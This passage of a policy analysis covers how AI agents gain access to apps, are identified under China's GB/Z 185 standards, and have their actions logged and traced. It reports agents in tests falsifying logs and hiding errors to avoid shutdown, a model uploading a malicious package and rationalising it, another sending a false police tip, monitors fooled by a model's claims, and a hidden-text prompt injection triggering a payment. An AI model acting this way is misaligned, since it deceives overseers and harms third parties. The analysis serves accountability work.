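Platforms say that they cannot protect accounts if unknown software operates them. The events of December 2025 partly support this. Doubao imitated human taps, as do malicious programs that empty bank accounts, so a bank's automatic controls had good reason to react. *Legal Daily* had already warned in June 2025, in an article that Huanqiu republished, that phone assistants using this method risked data leaks and stolen money. It had also found that some assistants switched on the accessibility service by default or offered no way to switch it off. ByteDance partly conceded the platforms' point when it withdrew Doubao from finance.

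Platforms have an even better argument when agents operate in messaging apps. An agent inside WeChat reads text from strangers, sees private conversations and can send messages, the combination that makes prompt injection dangerous. If an attacker takes it over, the user's contacts receive the fraudulent messages. The user's consent does not cover that risk, because the contacts did not choose the agent. Dual authorization would not give them a say either, but Tencent has some reason to protect them, since they are its customers too.

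The same argument is much weaker for comparing prices. Looking at a public product page exposes little, and a shop worried mainly about unauthorized purchases could use SAEP to forbid only simulated input or changes to content. At a Fudan University seminar described in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外* (宁, 2026), the lawyer Chi Cheng of King & Wood Mallesons proposed a similar division. Assistants would handle searches and tickets, while users would personally carry out or confirm actions that dispose of assets or affect their identity. Most speakers accepted an extra check for payments.

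Perplexity's conduct supports Amazon's argument about fraud. A shop has trouble investigating a suspicious order if it cannot tell whether the customer or an assistant placed it, and Perplexity chose not to provide the label that would have helped. But Amazon had already announced that it would not admit the assistant, so identifying it would have gotten it blocked. The next section covers honest identification, which is hard to expect from agent makers if a platform is allowed to use it to exclude every outside agent.

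Platforms also point to responsibility for transactions. If an assistant buys the wrong size or 20 copies of a book, the shop has to deal with the complaint. Ge Jiangqiu, a law professor at Fudan, argues in China Entrepreneur that the agent only assists or acts for its user, so the legal effects should fall on the user whatever technique the agent uses. The shop would then have a binding order, but it would still face the cost of returns and have to work out whether an agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind. These problems are better reasons to charge for returns or ask for confirmation than to exclude agents.

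### Whether a veto protects incumbents

Agent makers suspect that security is often a pretext. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. A commercial motive is plausible because apps earn money from advertisements and recommendations that people see while browsing and agents skip. In SMU's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall*, the computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham expects agents to threaten this revenue and thinks coexistence would require trade-offs such as paid interfaces and revenue sharing.

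The platforms' own products strengthen the suspicion. In 2025 Amazon introduced Buy for Me, a feature that buys goods from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Alibaba connected its assistant Qwen to Taobao and Alipay in January 2026, so it evidently considers shopping by agent safe enough when the agent is its own. A platform can test and monitor its own agent more easily than an outsider's, which may justify stricter conditions for outside agents but does not obviously justify excluding them no matter what conditions they meet.

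ByteDance, however, is a large challenger. It gained access to other companies' apps through a deal with a phone manufacturer and made its own apps available to Doubao from the first day. A single phone assistant that chose where millions of people shop could itself become a gatekeeper. Users might then be free to choose any shop but in practice follow Doubao's ranking. The October 2025 standard does not address this, although the April one requires agents to let users choose between apps of the same type.

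Zhai Wei, a competition scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law, argued at the Fudan seminar that some super-apps resemble essential facilities, and that a dominant company that turns away outside agents without good reason risks breaking China's Anti-Monopoly Law. The lawyer Jiang Guoqiang said Chinese law sets a fairly high bar for proving dominance. WeChat might meet it in messaging, but an individual bank probably would not.

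Zhai's second route is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which forbids a business, dominant or not, to make its product maliciously incompatible with another's. But the ban protects only products provided lawfully, and the dispute is over whether Doubao may lawfully operate an app against its owner's wishes. The law also forbids circumventing another company's technical protections to obtain its data, so Tencent could cite it too. Chi warned against treating every workaround as illegal or everything a user wants as legitimate, and would have courts weigh users' benefits, the effect on competition and whether a milder restriction would be enough.

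Several speakers cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places duties on designated "gatekeepers" without requiring proof of abuse in each case. Its main interoperability duty concerns operating systems and virtual assistants, so it would more clearly help a company that wants the same phone functions as Apple's or Google's assistant than one that wants access to an online shop. The speakers' other European example, the order that Meta readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp, came from a case the European Commission opened under ordinary antitrust law.

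The facts of the two disputes support letting platforms veto particular actions more than letting them veto agents entirely. Payments, messages to other people and account changes can harm someone other than the user, and the platform often has to deal with the result. Neither Amazon nor the Chinese platforms have publicly shown a danger from searching and comparing that would justify overriding the user's choice.

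### What the Implementation Opinions leave undecided

The Opinions encourage connection between agents and apps. Item 3 calls for faster work on standard interfaces between agents and application services, and for wider use of protocols that let agents work together. Item 4 describes a future "intelligent internet" with trusted interconnection. With standard interfaces, agents would not need to simulate taps on a screen, and an app could grant access to its search function while withholding payment. However, the Opinions do not require anyone to provide these interfaces.

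Item 13 mentions fair competition and "fair and reasonable platform rules". In Geopolitechs' translation, it refers to platforms that develop and distribute agents, and to service providers. That wording covers a store that sells agents much more clearly than a messaging or shopping app that an agent tries to access. The ministries leave industry associations and major enterprises to draft self-regulatory rules on competition, and those enterprises would presumably include the companies now in dispute.

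Item 6 does not settle whether the user's authorization is enough when the app's owner objects. ByteDance can cite the user's final say, and Tencent can reply that this concerns the relationship between users and their agents, not access to WeChat.

A mandatory national standard on agent safety, which China's standards administration approved for drafting in July 2026, could provide a binding answer. It will cover agents offered to the public, under the CAC's supervision. The announcement, carried by Xinhua, lists the risks that prompted the standard, which are data leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention. Disputes over access to other companies' apps are not among them.

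## How agents are identified and registered

A platform has to recognise agents before it can admit some and refuse others. The label that Perplexity left out of its requests would have shown Amazon which product was visiting, but any other program could copy that line of text, so reliable identification needs something harder to forge.

It also has to cover which agent this is, who built it, who runs it, and for whom it acts. A start-up may have built the travel agent from the earlier example, a travel company may run it, and a customer may have sent it to book a room. If the agent repeatedly books the same room, the hotel needs the travel company to stop it, the start-up to fix it, and the customer to resolve the charges.

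None of these facts gives the agent permission to do anything. A passport identifies its holder, but they need a power of attorney to show what they may sign for another person. Engineers often put the digital versions of both into one credential, which makes them easy to confuse. A hotel can be certain which agent it is dealing with without knowing whether the customer agreed to a 900-yuan room.

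### China's seven documents on connecting agents

On 26 June 2026, China's standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, a series of guiding technical documents on how agents from different companies find and work with one another. The documents are not binding by themselves. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European industry, reports that officials wanted to fix weak traceability and connect agents that cannot yet work together. The series is also meant to help companies launch products sooner by letting them plug in standard components, according to a state television report cited in Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China's first connectivity standard* (2026).

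CESI, the Chinese standards institute, led the drafting with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight documents, but the official list has seven. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains what each part covers:

| Part | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The roles of users, agents and the services that connect them |
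| 2 | Identity code | How to encode, assign and manage codes |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication |
| 4 | Agent description | What an agent can do, and how to publish and update this |
| 5 | Agent discovery | How to find a suitable agent |
| 6 | Agent interaction | One-to-one, group and mixed exchanges |
| 7 | Tool invocation | Processes and data formats for calling outside tools |

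Suppose a hotel chain wants other companies' agents to be able to deal with its booking agent. It applies to a registration service provider, which verifies the agent, opens an account for it, allocates an identity code and issues credentials. Anyone can copy the code, so the agent uses its credentials to prove that the code is its own, typically by signing a message with a secret key.

The chain then publishes a description of what its agent can do, such as booking and changing rooms in 40 hotels. When a customer's travel agent looks for a room in Shanghai, a discovery service compares the request with the published descriptions and returns the hotel agent as a match. The two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The hotel's side also uses the authentication result to decide what the travel agent may ask for, so a known business partner might get access to discounted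 rates unavailable to a stranger.

If they agree on a room, the hotel agent makes a tool call to the chain's reservation system. When the chain retires the agent, the registration provider revokes its identity. The provider can also suspend an agent, for example while the chain investigates a break-in, and reactivate it later.

### The identity code and the first 2,000

MIIT describes the identity code as part of a hierarchical system in which each code belongs to exactly one agent. In a hierarchical identifier, such as a telephone number, the first part identifies a group and the last part identifies one member of it. The ministry's explanation does not give the code's length or what its characters mean.

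Humanoid robots have a separate scheme, whose 29-character code could be mistaken for the agent code. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, the first two characters stand for the country, the next four for the company and the next six for the product model, which leaves 17. CESI helped organise both schemes, so the agent code may resemble the robot code, but this is a guess.

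It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Thousands of people run their own copies of OpenClaw, each with different permissions and memories, and a copy may create sub-agents that exist for a few seconds. If the program's maker receives one code for all copies, an investigator can trace a bad payment to the maker but not to the copy that sent it. Giving every copy and sub-agent its own code would solve this but make the registry much larger.

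According to Yicai, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in July that the scheme had issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. TMTPost's *360获颁首批智能体身份码节点* describes the same ceremony in Beijing as the award of the first identity code "nodes", including one to the security company 360 Group. A node is probably a level of the hierarchy from which a company can issue codes to its own agents, in which case both reports may be right.

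The figure is plausible for a pilot, but it comes from the scheme's promoters, and neither report shows how many of the agents are in use. It is also less than a tenth of the number of OpenClaw installations that the police notification centre counted in China in March.

### Plans to make the code compulsory

The standards administration intends to make the identity code document a mandatory national standard once pilot organisations have tested it and provided enough feedback. SESEC gives no date, and the plan does not cover the other subjects in the series. Pilots of the connection protocols began before publication. Ma reports that 27 organisations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, were among the first participants approved in December 2025.

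If the plan goes ahead, every agent operating in China, including those of foreign companies, may need a code. The plan is separate from the mandatory standard on agent safety that the administration approved for drafting in July.

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has drafted security requirements for agents that interact with each other or with outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) summarises the draft, which recommends that agent service providers authenticate agents, control their access and secure their communications. The draft also covers registration, discovery and tool calls. The risks it addresses include impersonation and "cascading hallucinations", where one agent produces a false claim and others build on it. Identity checks help against impersonation but do little against cascading hallucinations, since a correctly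 identified agent can still pass on a false claim.

The draft is a practice guide, which ranks below a national standard. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the consultation ran for only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August. Its timeline ends there, and it is unclear whether TC260 has since finalised the guide.

In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, opened a second identity network for trial use, with centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere. Securities Times (2026) reports that the network registers identifiers, verifies identities and helps agents find each other. These functions overlap heavily with GB/Z 185. The report does not mention the GB/Z codes, so a company might have to register the same agent twice.

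### What other proposals would attach to an agent

Researchers outside China proposed identifiers for agents well before the GB/Z series. In the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues suggest giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aircraft IDs, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. Someone dealing with the instance could use its ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact to shut it down. The researchers consider IDs most justified for systems that can have large effects, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people, and do not propose them for every chatbot.

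*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on the person behind the agent. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the user has allowed. In the travel example, the hotel could verify that the customer had authorized this agent to book a room and that the authorization had not expired. The GB/Z code alone would give the hotel only the agent's registered identity.

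Several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) also separate these questions. *AIP* (2026), an agent identity protocol, uses one token to verify an agent's identity and another to trace its authority back to a named person. A separate manifest lists the agent's capabilities. *MACP* (Li and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the Chinese series and even uses the term "Agent Identity Code". Each gateway keeps a full directory of only its own agents and sends other gateways short summaries of what those agents can do, so no central directory has to hold all the details.

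The draft by Ni and colleagues asks for the most evidence before an agent gets a credential. An applicant would have to supply several proofs, which could include:

- a signature showing that the agent holds the right secret key;
- a technical report on the state of the device or software environment it runs in;
- an "AI bill of materials" listing its models, datasets and other components;
- an endorsement signed by its provider;
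- a cryptographic link to the person or organisational role it acts for.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes anchoring agents' identities in hardware. This is meant to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one operator creates many false identities, for example to flood a shop with reviews. An attacker can generate a million keys in software almost for free, but would have to pay for a million separate chips.

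These drafts are all provisional and lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. One on agent identity by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) lapsed in May 2026.

NIST has not proposed its own identifier. In its February concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents, it asked about non-repudiation, which means a party cannot later credibly deny an action. This is difficult for agents even with perfect signatures, because a user may accept that the agent sent an order but deny having asked for it.

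| Proposal | What it would attach to an agent |
|---|---|
| GB/Z 185 | A registered code, a credential and a description of capabilities |
| Chan and colleagues | An ID for each instance, with information such as certifications and contacts |
| South and colleagues | Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them |
| *AIP* | Proof of identity, a chain back to a named person and a list of capabilities |
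| Ni and colleagues | A credential backed by evidence about software, components, provider and user |
| Drake | An identity tied to hardware |
| NIST | Nothing new so far; existing identity standards |

### What a valid code proves

When the hotel receives a request with a valid code and signature, it can conclude that someone with the right key sent it, though the sender could be a thief who copied the key. The hotel can also find out who registered the agent, which is useful after an accident and may make companies more careful beforehand.

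A valid code also does not show that the agent is safe. MIIT mentions verification at registration but no safety test. An agent hijacked by a malicious web page keeps its code while it follows the attacker's instructions. *AIP* places the prevention of prompt injection outside the protocol's scope, but it offers quick revocation, which shortens the time an attacker can use a hijacked agent.

The code also does not prove that the model is still the one the provider registered. A company can switch to a cheaper model without changing the code. The device report and bill of materials in the draft by Ni and colleagues would help, but only if somebody checks them again after each update. Many harnesses also send their requests to a model on another company's servers. A report about the user's device cannot confirm what runs on those servers, so the model company would have to provide its own proof.

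Unregistered agents are the hardest problem. Doubao's phone assistant taps the screen as the phone's owner would, and Perplexity's Comet works through the customer's own browser. A website can require a code from every visitor that identifies itself as an agent, but an agent that passes for a person won't provide one. To close this gap, the website would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they are human.

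Registration works best where both the service and the operators of the agents using it have a reason to take part. A bank that opens a payment interface to 200 business partners can refuse every request without a valid credential, and the partners will register their agents because they want access. A public website gains much less from registration because it has to stay open to unregistered visitors.

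### Privacy and surveillance

An agent that reads its owner's mail, books doctor's appointments and shops leaves a more revealing trail than most single accounts. If it shows the same identification code everywhere, companies can combine their records into a profile of the owner. A state that can look up the owner of any code could do the same on a much larger scale, and Chinese users have few practical ways to challenge this.

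China has already had this argument about identifying people online. In July 2025, it introduced a national online ID that lets users prove their identity to a website without handing over their name and document number. The authorities say this reduces how much personal information people share, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. When the government proposed the scheme, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that it could let the state monitor what everyone does online.

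Both sides have a point, because they are worried about different observers. A code can hide a customer's name from a hotel while the registry still has it on record. The official reply is a good answer to fears about careless companies and data thieves, but not to fear of the state.

How much information a registry collects depends partly on technical choices. *MACP* mentions two common ways to check whether a credential is still valid. The hotel can ask the issuer about a particular credential, but then the issuer learns that this agent is dealing with this hotel. Or the hotel can download the full list of revoked credentials and check it privately, so that the issuer learns almost nothing, though the list may be a few hours old. Agents could also use a different identifier with each company, which would make records harder to combine. Chan and colleagues' reasoning suggests limiting compulsory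 IDs to payments and similar actions, which would keep much everyday use out of the registry.

### Whether Chinese and Western systems will fit together

MIIT argues that international protocols such as MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, have not produced a consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. China is also promoting its alternative abroad. An English translation of the standards is already public, and Yicai reports that Russian and Arabic versions will follow, as will cooperation with Southeast Asian countries. SESEC thinks China is highly likely to propose its protocols to international standards bodies.

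Some Chinese developers, however, work with international standards. CESI's staff helped write an IETF draft, and researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have submitted an architecture for agent collaboration to the IETF. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) presents a Chinese open-source system that uses decentralized identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. OpenClaw users can install it as a skill. Its users control their identity with their own cryptographic keys, whereas under GB/Z 185 registration providers allocate the codes. This user control makes an AWiki identity weaker evidence of who is legally responsible, since holding a key does not by itself reveal the holder's name.

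Differences in code formats are manageable. Ni and colleagues suggest translating between formats, synchronising identifiers across systems, or building a common framework that can read them all. Agreeing on whom to trust is harder. A Chinese bank that can read an American agent's credential still has to decide whether to trust the company that issued it, and the bank's regulator may not allow it to do so.

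If the Chinese code becomes mandatory, a foreign company could give its agent a second identity for use in China. This would cost little if registration only required a form, but far more if it also required local testing or a Chinese legal entity. In that case, some smaller companies would probably stay out of the market.

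## How an agent's actions are recorded and traced

An investigator can use an identity code to find the company that registered an agent, but needs the agent's action log to find out what the agent did.

### What belongs in the log

In the earlier example, a travel agent with a 2,000-yuan budget paid 640 yuan for a hotel room. A useful log of that payment has at least seven entries:

| Entry | Example | Use in an investigation |
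|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Book a trip to Shanghai for under 2,000 yuan" | Comparing the action with the request |
| Permission in force | Trains and hotels, 2,000 yuan, until Friday at 18:00 | Checking whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Model version | The exact release, with the harness and its skills | Repeating the run under the same conditions |
| Tool call | Pay 640 yuan to the hotel | Establishing the exact action |
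| Result | Payment confirmed, with a reference number | Matching the log to the bank's records |
| Human approval | The user's answer and the text on the screen | Establishing what the user agreed to |
| Time | 10:04:12 | Putting events in order |

The log has to record the permissions an agent had when it acted. Permissions can change within a day, so a list of the current ones cannot show whether the agent exceeded its authority earlier. The log also has to record the summary the user saw before approving an action. Otherwise, a user who was misled by the agent's summary would look careless.

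The result of a tool call includes whatever the agent read, such as a web page or an email. Many logs leave this content out to save space, even though it is where an investigator would find a prompt injection.

### Working back from a bad payment

Suppose a customer discovers that the travel agent has paid the fake 1,900-yuan hotel deposit from the earlier example. The bank's record shows the time, the recipient and the credential that authorized the payment. The credential identifies the agent, and the agent's registration identifies the travel company that runs it. An investigator then finds the tool call with the same payment reference in the company's log, along with the grant from the customer the agent was acting for.

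The investigator then reads backwards from the payment. The entry just before it contains the hotel's web page, including hidden text containing an instruction to pay the deposit. The instruction therefore came from whoever planted the text, not from the customer.

Any of these links can be missing. If the agent logged in with the customer's password, the bank's record leads only to the customer. If the travel company gives all its agents one shared credential, the investigator can identify the company but not the agent that paid. Without a common reference number, investigators have to match records by time and amount, which is hopeless when hundreds of agents are booking similar rooms in the same minute. In an office, the log should also name the employee who set the agent's permissions, because that employee's decision may be the one that needs explaining.

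### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A company that keeps its own log may want to change it after an accident. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable with a hash function, H, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a very different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two different records with the same hash.

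In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The first record uses an agreed starting value, h(0). In the four records below, the agent paid 300 yuan more than the user approved. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Record | Stored hash | Hash after someone edits record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 User grants 2,000 yuan for the trip | 7c1e | 7c1e |
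| 2 | 10:02 Agent finds a room | b05a | b05a |
| 3 | 10:03 User approves 640 yuan | 41f9 | d2c8 |
| 4 | 10:04 Agent pays 940 yuan | 9e37 | 06ab |

Suppose the company changes record 3 to "User approves 940 yuan". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets the hash d2c8 for that record instead of the stored 41f9. Since each hash feeds into the next, record 4's hash no longer matches either.

A company that controls the whole log can get around this check. It can edit record 3, then recalculate and store the last two hashes, which makes the chain consistent again. It can also delete record 4, which removes the payment from the log and leaves three records that still form a valid chain.

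To prevent both tricks, someone outside the company, such as the bank or the customer, has to keep a copy of the last hash, 9e37. Because 9e37 depends on all four records, that copy is enough to expose an edit anywhere in the chain or a missing record at the end. The company also has to hand over new hashes often. If it does so once a day, it can still rewrite everything recorded since the last handover.

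An outside copy does not reveal actions that were never logged or entries that were false when written. If the agent also paid 500 yuan through a browser window that the logging software does not cover, there is no fifth record and the chain looks complete. If the agent writes its own log, it could record an approval that the user never gave, and the chain would preserve that entry as reliably as a true one.

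Agents have falsified records in tests. In the ten-model study mentioned earlier, agents facing a possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating, according to Concordia AI's newsletter aisafetychina, which gives no separate rate for this behavior. Anthropic's case studies of misaligned agents include one agent that altered records and another that mislabelled a transcript.

These findings are a good reason to have a separate program, rather than the agent, write the log. The program should create each record from the actual tool call and store it where the agent cannot edit or delete it. An investigator can then compare the log with records the agent's operator does not control, such as a bank statement, which may also reveal payments missing from the log.

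### What a blockchain would add

Item 7 of the Implementation Opinions raises the possibility of using blockchain to trace agents' behaviour in key scenarios. A blockchain is essentially a hash chain that several organisations copy, with rules for agreeing on each addition. One company cannot rewrite or shorten the record unnoticed, because its version would no longer match the copies held outside the company.

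The protection depends on who the other members are. If they all belong to the same corporate group, they can agree to rewrite the chain. Like any hash chain, a blockchain also does not prevent actions from being left out or recorded falsely, because its members can agree only on what someone submits to them.

For an agent that works inside one company, depositing the latest hash with a regulator or an independent timestamp service would give much the same protection as a blockchain at far lower cost. A blockchain makes more sense when companies that do not trust each other need a common record. Agent payments are a plausible case, because a travel company, a hotel and a bank may all dispute what happened. China's payment convention asks members to explore tamper-proof evidence, which could take this form.

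According to Geopolitechs' translation, item 7 is meant to prevent major risks from improper conduct by agents. A record can discourage misconduct and help a company fix a fault before it recurs, but by the time a payment is recorded on the chain, the money has gone. Stopping improper conduct before it causes a loss would require the embedded rules and behavioural guardrails that item 7 also mentions.

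In September 2026, according to 虎嗅网, the China Internet Network Information Center, which manages .cn domain names, opened a platform called ATI that offers agents identity checks and "transparent logs". Such logs usually record the certificates that an authority issues, so that outsiders can spot a forged one. If ATI works the same way, it will help establish which agent made a payment but won't record the payment itself. 虎嗅网 considers accountability the least mature part of China's emerging system, behind identity and authorization.

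### Which logs the law requires

Item 7 creates no duty to keep a log, so the binding rule in China is Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law. The Chinese text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* requires network operators to record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months.

This duty covers agents that run on an organisation's network in China, whether they book trains or help doctors with diagnoses, but it is much less useful for tracing what they did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the required records as security logs, which typically record connections, logins and faults. If an agent made a payment, the log might record that a server contacted the bank at 10:04, but not the user's instruction, the permission in force or the approval. A company could therefore comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct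 the payment. The duty also does little about a private user who runs OpenClaw on a laptop, since officials are unlikely to inspect home computers.

China's E-Commerce Law requires shopping platforms to keep transaction information for at least three years, so a platform may still have a record of an agent's order long after the agent's operator has deleted the log.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the match, only for remote biometric identification. It does not specifically require a recruitment agent's log to include the permission in force or the model version, though technical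 standards may specify these details.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, so someone investigating a recruitment agent may need to collect some logs from the employer that uses it and others from the company that built it.

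| Rule | Who has the duty | Which agents | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions, item 7 | No company | Key application scenarios | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 | Network operators | Agents on networks in China, at any level of risk | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers, who must build in logging | High-risk agents | None in this article |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers | High-risk agents, for logs the provider controls | Six months |
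| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | High-risk agents, for logs the deployer controls | Six months |

The three AI Act duties are among the high-risk duties that the EU has postponed, and they will not apply to the travel agent even after they take effect. China's older law already applies to many more agents, but the records it requires contain less information about each agent's decisions.

Six months can also be too short. An attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory may wait much longer for the right task to trigger them, and by then the company may have deleted the record of where the instructions came from.

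### Why an action log does not explain the action

A complete log can show that an agent paid a stranger after reading a certain page, but this sequence doesn't prove that the page caused the payment. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may leave out or misstate what influenced the action, because the model generates it the same way it generates any other text.

Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but there is newer evidence from a case with real victims.

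In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was inside a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

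In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw single tool results without the rest of the transcript were also much more likely to take them as signs of a real system.

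If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks more than it did. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing its task.

In another case, stated reasoning was a better guide to the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked significantly less often, as one would expect if the assumption mattered. An investigator can't tell these two cases apart from the transcripts alone, so stated reasoning is worth keeping as a lead that investigators still have to test.

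Such a test requires everything the model received and access to the same model version, and Anthropic had both. If a company rents a model over the internet, the provider may have retired it by the time an investigation begins, and some providers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### Finding the cause among several agents

Suppose the train and hotel sub-agents from the earlier example, each with its own 2,000-yuan limit, both spend 1,200 yuan. Each sub-agent's log shows spending within its limit, so an investigator would have to combine the two logs to see that the trip is 400 yuan over budget.

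A common test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without a given action. Here the customer would have stayed within budget if either sub-agent had not paid, or if the parent agent had split the budget between them instead of giving both the full amount. The test therefore identifies all three agents as causes. The best remedy is a shared counter, which does not appear in any of their logs because nobody built one.

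Even the order of events may be uncertain. If two companies' clocks differ by three seconds, no one can tell from the timestamps which of two payments a second apart came first. Companies can reduce the problem by attaching the same task number to every record for a job. An agent can also log the hash of each message it receives, which links its reply to that message. These methods work only if all the companies adopt compatible formats and hand over their logs when something goes wrong.

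Software can help people read these records. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG examines an agent's actions and identifies where a risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. According to aisafetychina, its developers argue that it diagnoses failures better than the leading general models they compared it with. Such a tool might trace the overspending to the parent agent's instructions. Whether the travel company or the sub-agents' makers should pay for it is a separate legal question.

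### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote as if it were a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description in the area. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that the model was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performing them.

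Anthropic had instructed Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms in general. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) nevertheless classes the forms at issue as sensitive ones that Claude should not have submitted. If a log contained only the tool call, Claude would appear to have ignored its limits. If the log also contained the instructions, a reader could see that some of the fault lies with the people who set those limits, unless submitting a false lead in a murder case counts as "destructive".

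Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's tip records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police website had a record of the tip throughout those weeks, but it did not help because nobody there knew that an AI model had written the tip, which claimed to come from a witness. Anthropic itself made the connection between the tip and the company. A legal deadline for reporting incidents could have shortened the last nine days, but only earlier detection could have shortened the 72 days before them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports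 that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

The break-ins during cybersecurity tests had gone unnoticed for even longer. The earliest ones that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April, but the company began reviewing the transcripts only on 23 July. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set containing another break-in, from January, which it identified only after finding that set in August. If Anthropic had deleted its records after six months, the minimum retention period under both Chinese and EU rules, it might never have found the January break-in.

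Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. That was too many for people to read, but automated review also makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review the model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's claims about a simulation as true.

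US Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Companies that use agents could ask themselves the same questions. Most have far fewer specialists than Anthropic and will probably open a log only after a customer complains. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring earlier review, since Article 26 requires deployers to monitor their systems, but only if those systems are high-risk.

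### The cost to privacy

A travel-booking agent's log may contain its user's calendar, payment details and hotel, as well as messages from friends who never agreed to be recorded. An office agent's log can show an employer how a worker spent each hour of the day. If the software records tool calls in full, the log may also contain working passwords and tokens, which makes it valuable to thieves.

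China's Personal Information Protection Law generally limits storage to the shortest period necessary for the purpose, and the EU's GDPR has a similar rule. A company that keeps every transcript forever for safety could therefore meet the six-month minimum and still break data protection law. Chinese network operators must also assist police and state security agencies with investigations, so fuller logs could give the state much more information about people's lives.

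Companies can reduce the risk by removing passwords before they write a record, restricting who may read the log, and deleting the most sensitive content early. But early deletion can destroy evidence. If the travel company deletes its copy of the hotel's web page after 30 days, it can still prove that the agent paid the deposit, but it loses the hidden instruction to pay it.

A company can delete records older than six months from a hash chain and keep the hash of the last deleted record as the new starting value, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Deleting data from a blockchain is much harder because every member has a copy. Members should therefore store only hashes on the blockchain and leave the records with the companies that made them.

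A hash can reveal personal data if the record is easy to guess. For example, someone can find out which phone number produced a hash by trying every possible number. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to each record before hashing it and keep that value off the blockchain. If the company later deletes both the record and the random value, the other members cannot trace the remaining hash back to the person.

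## How agents are restrained, monitored and stopped while running

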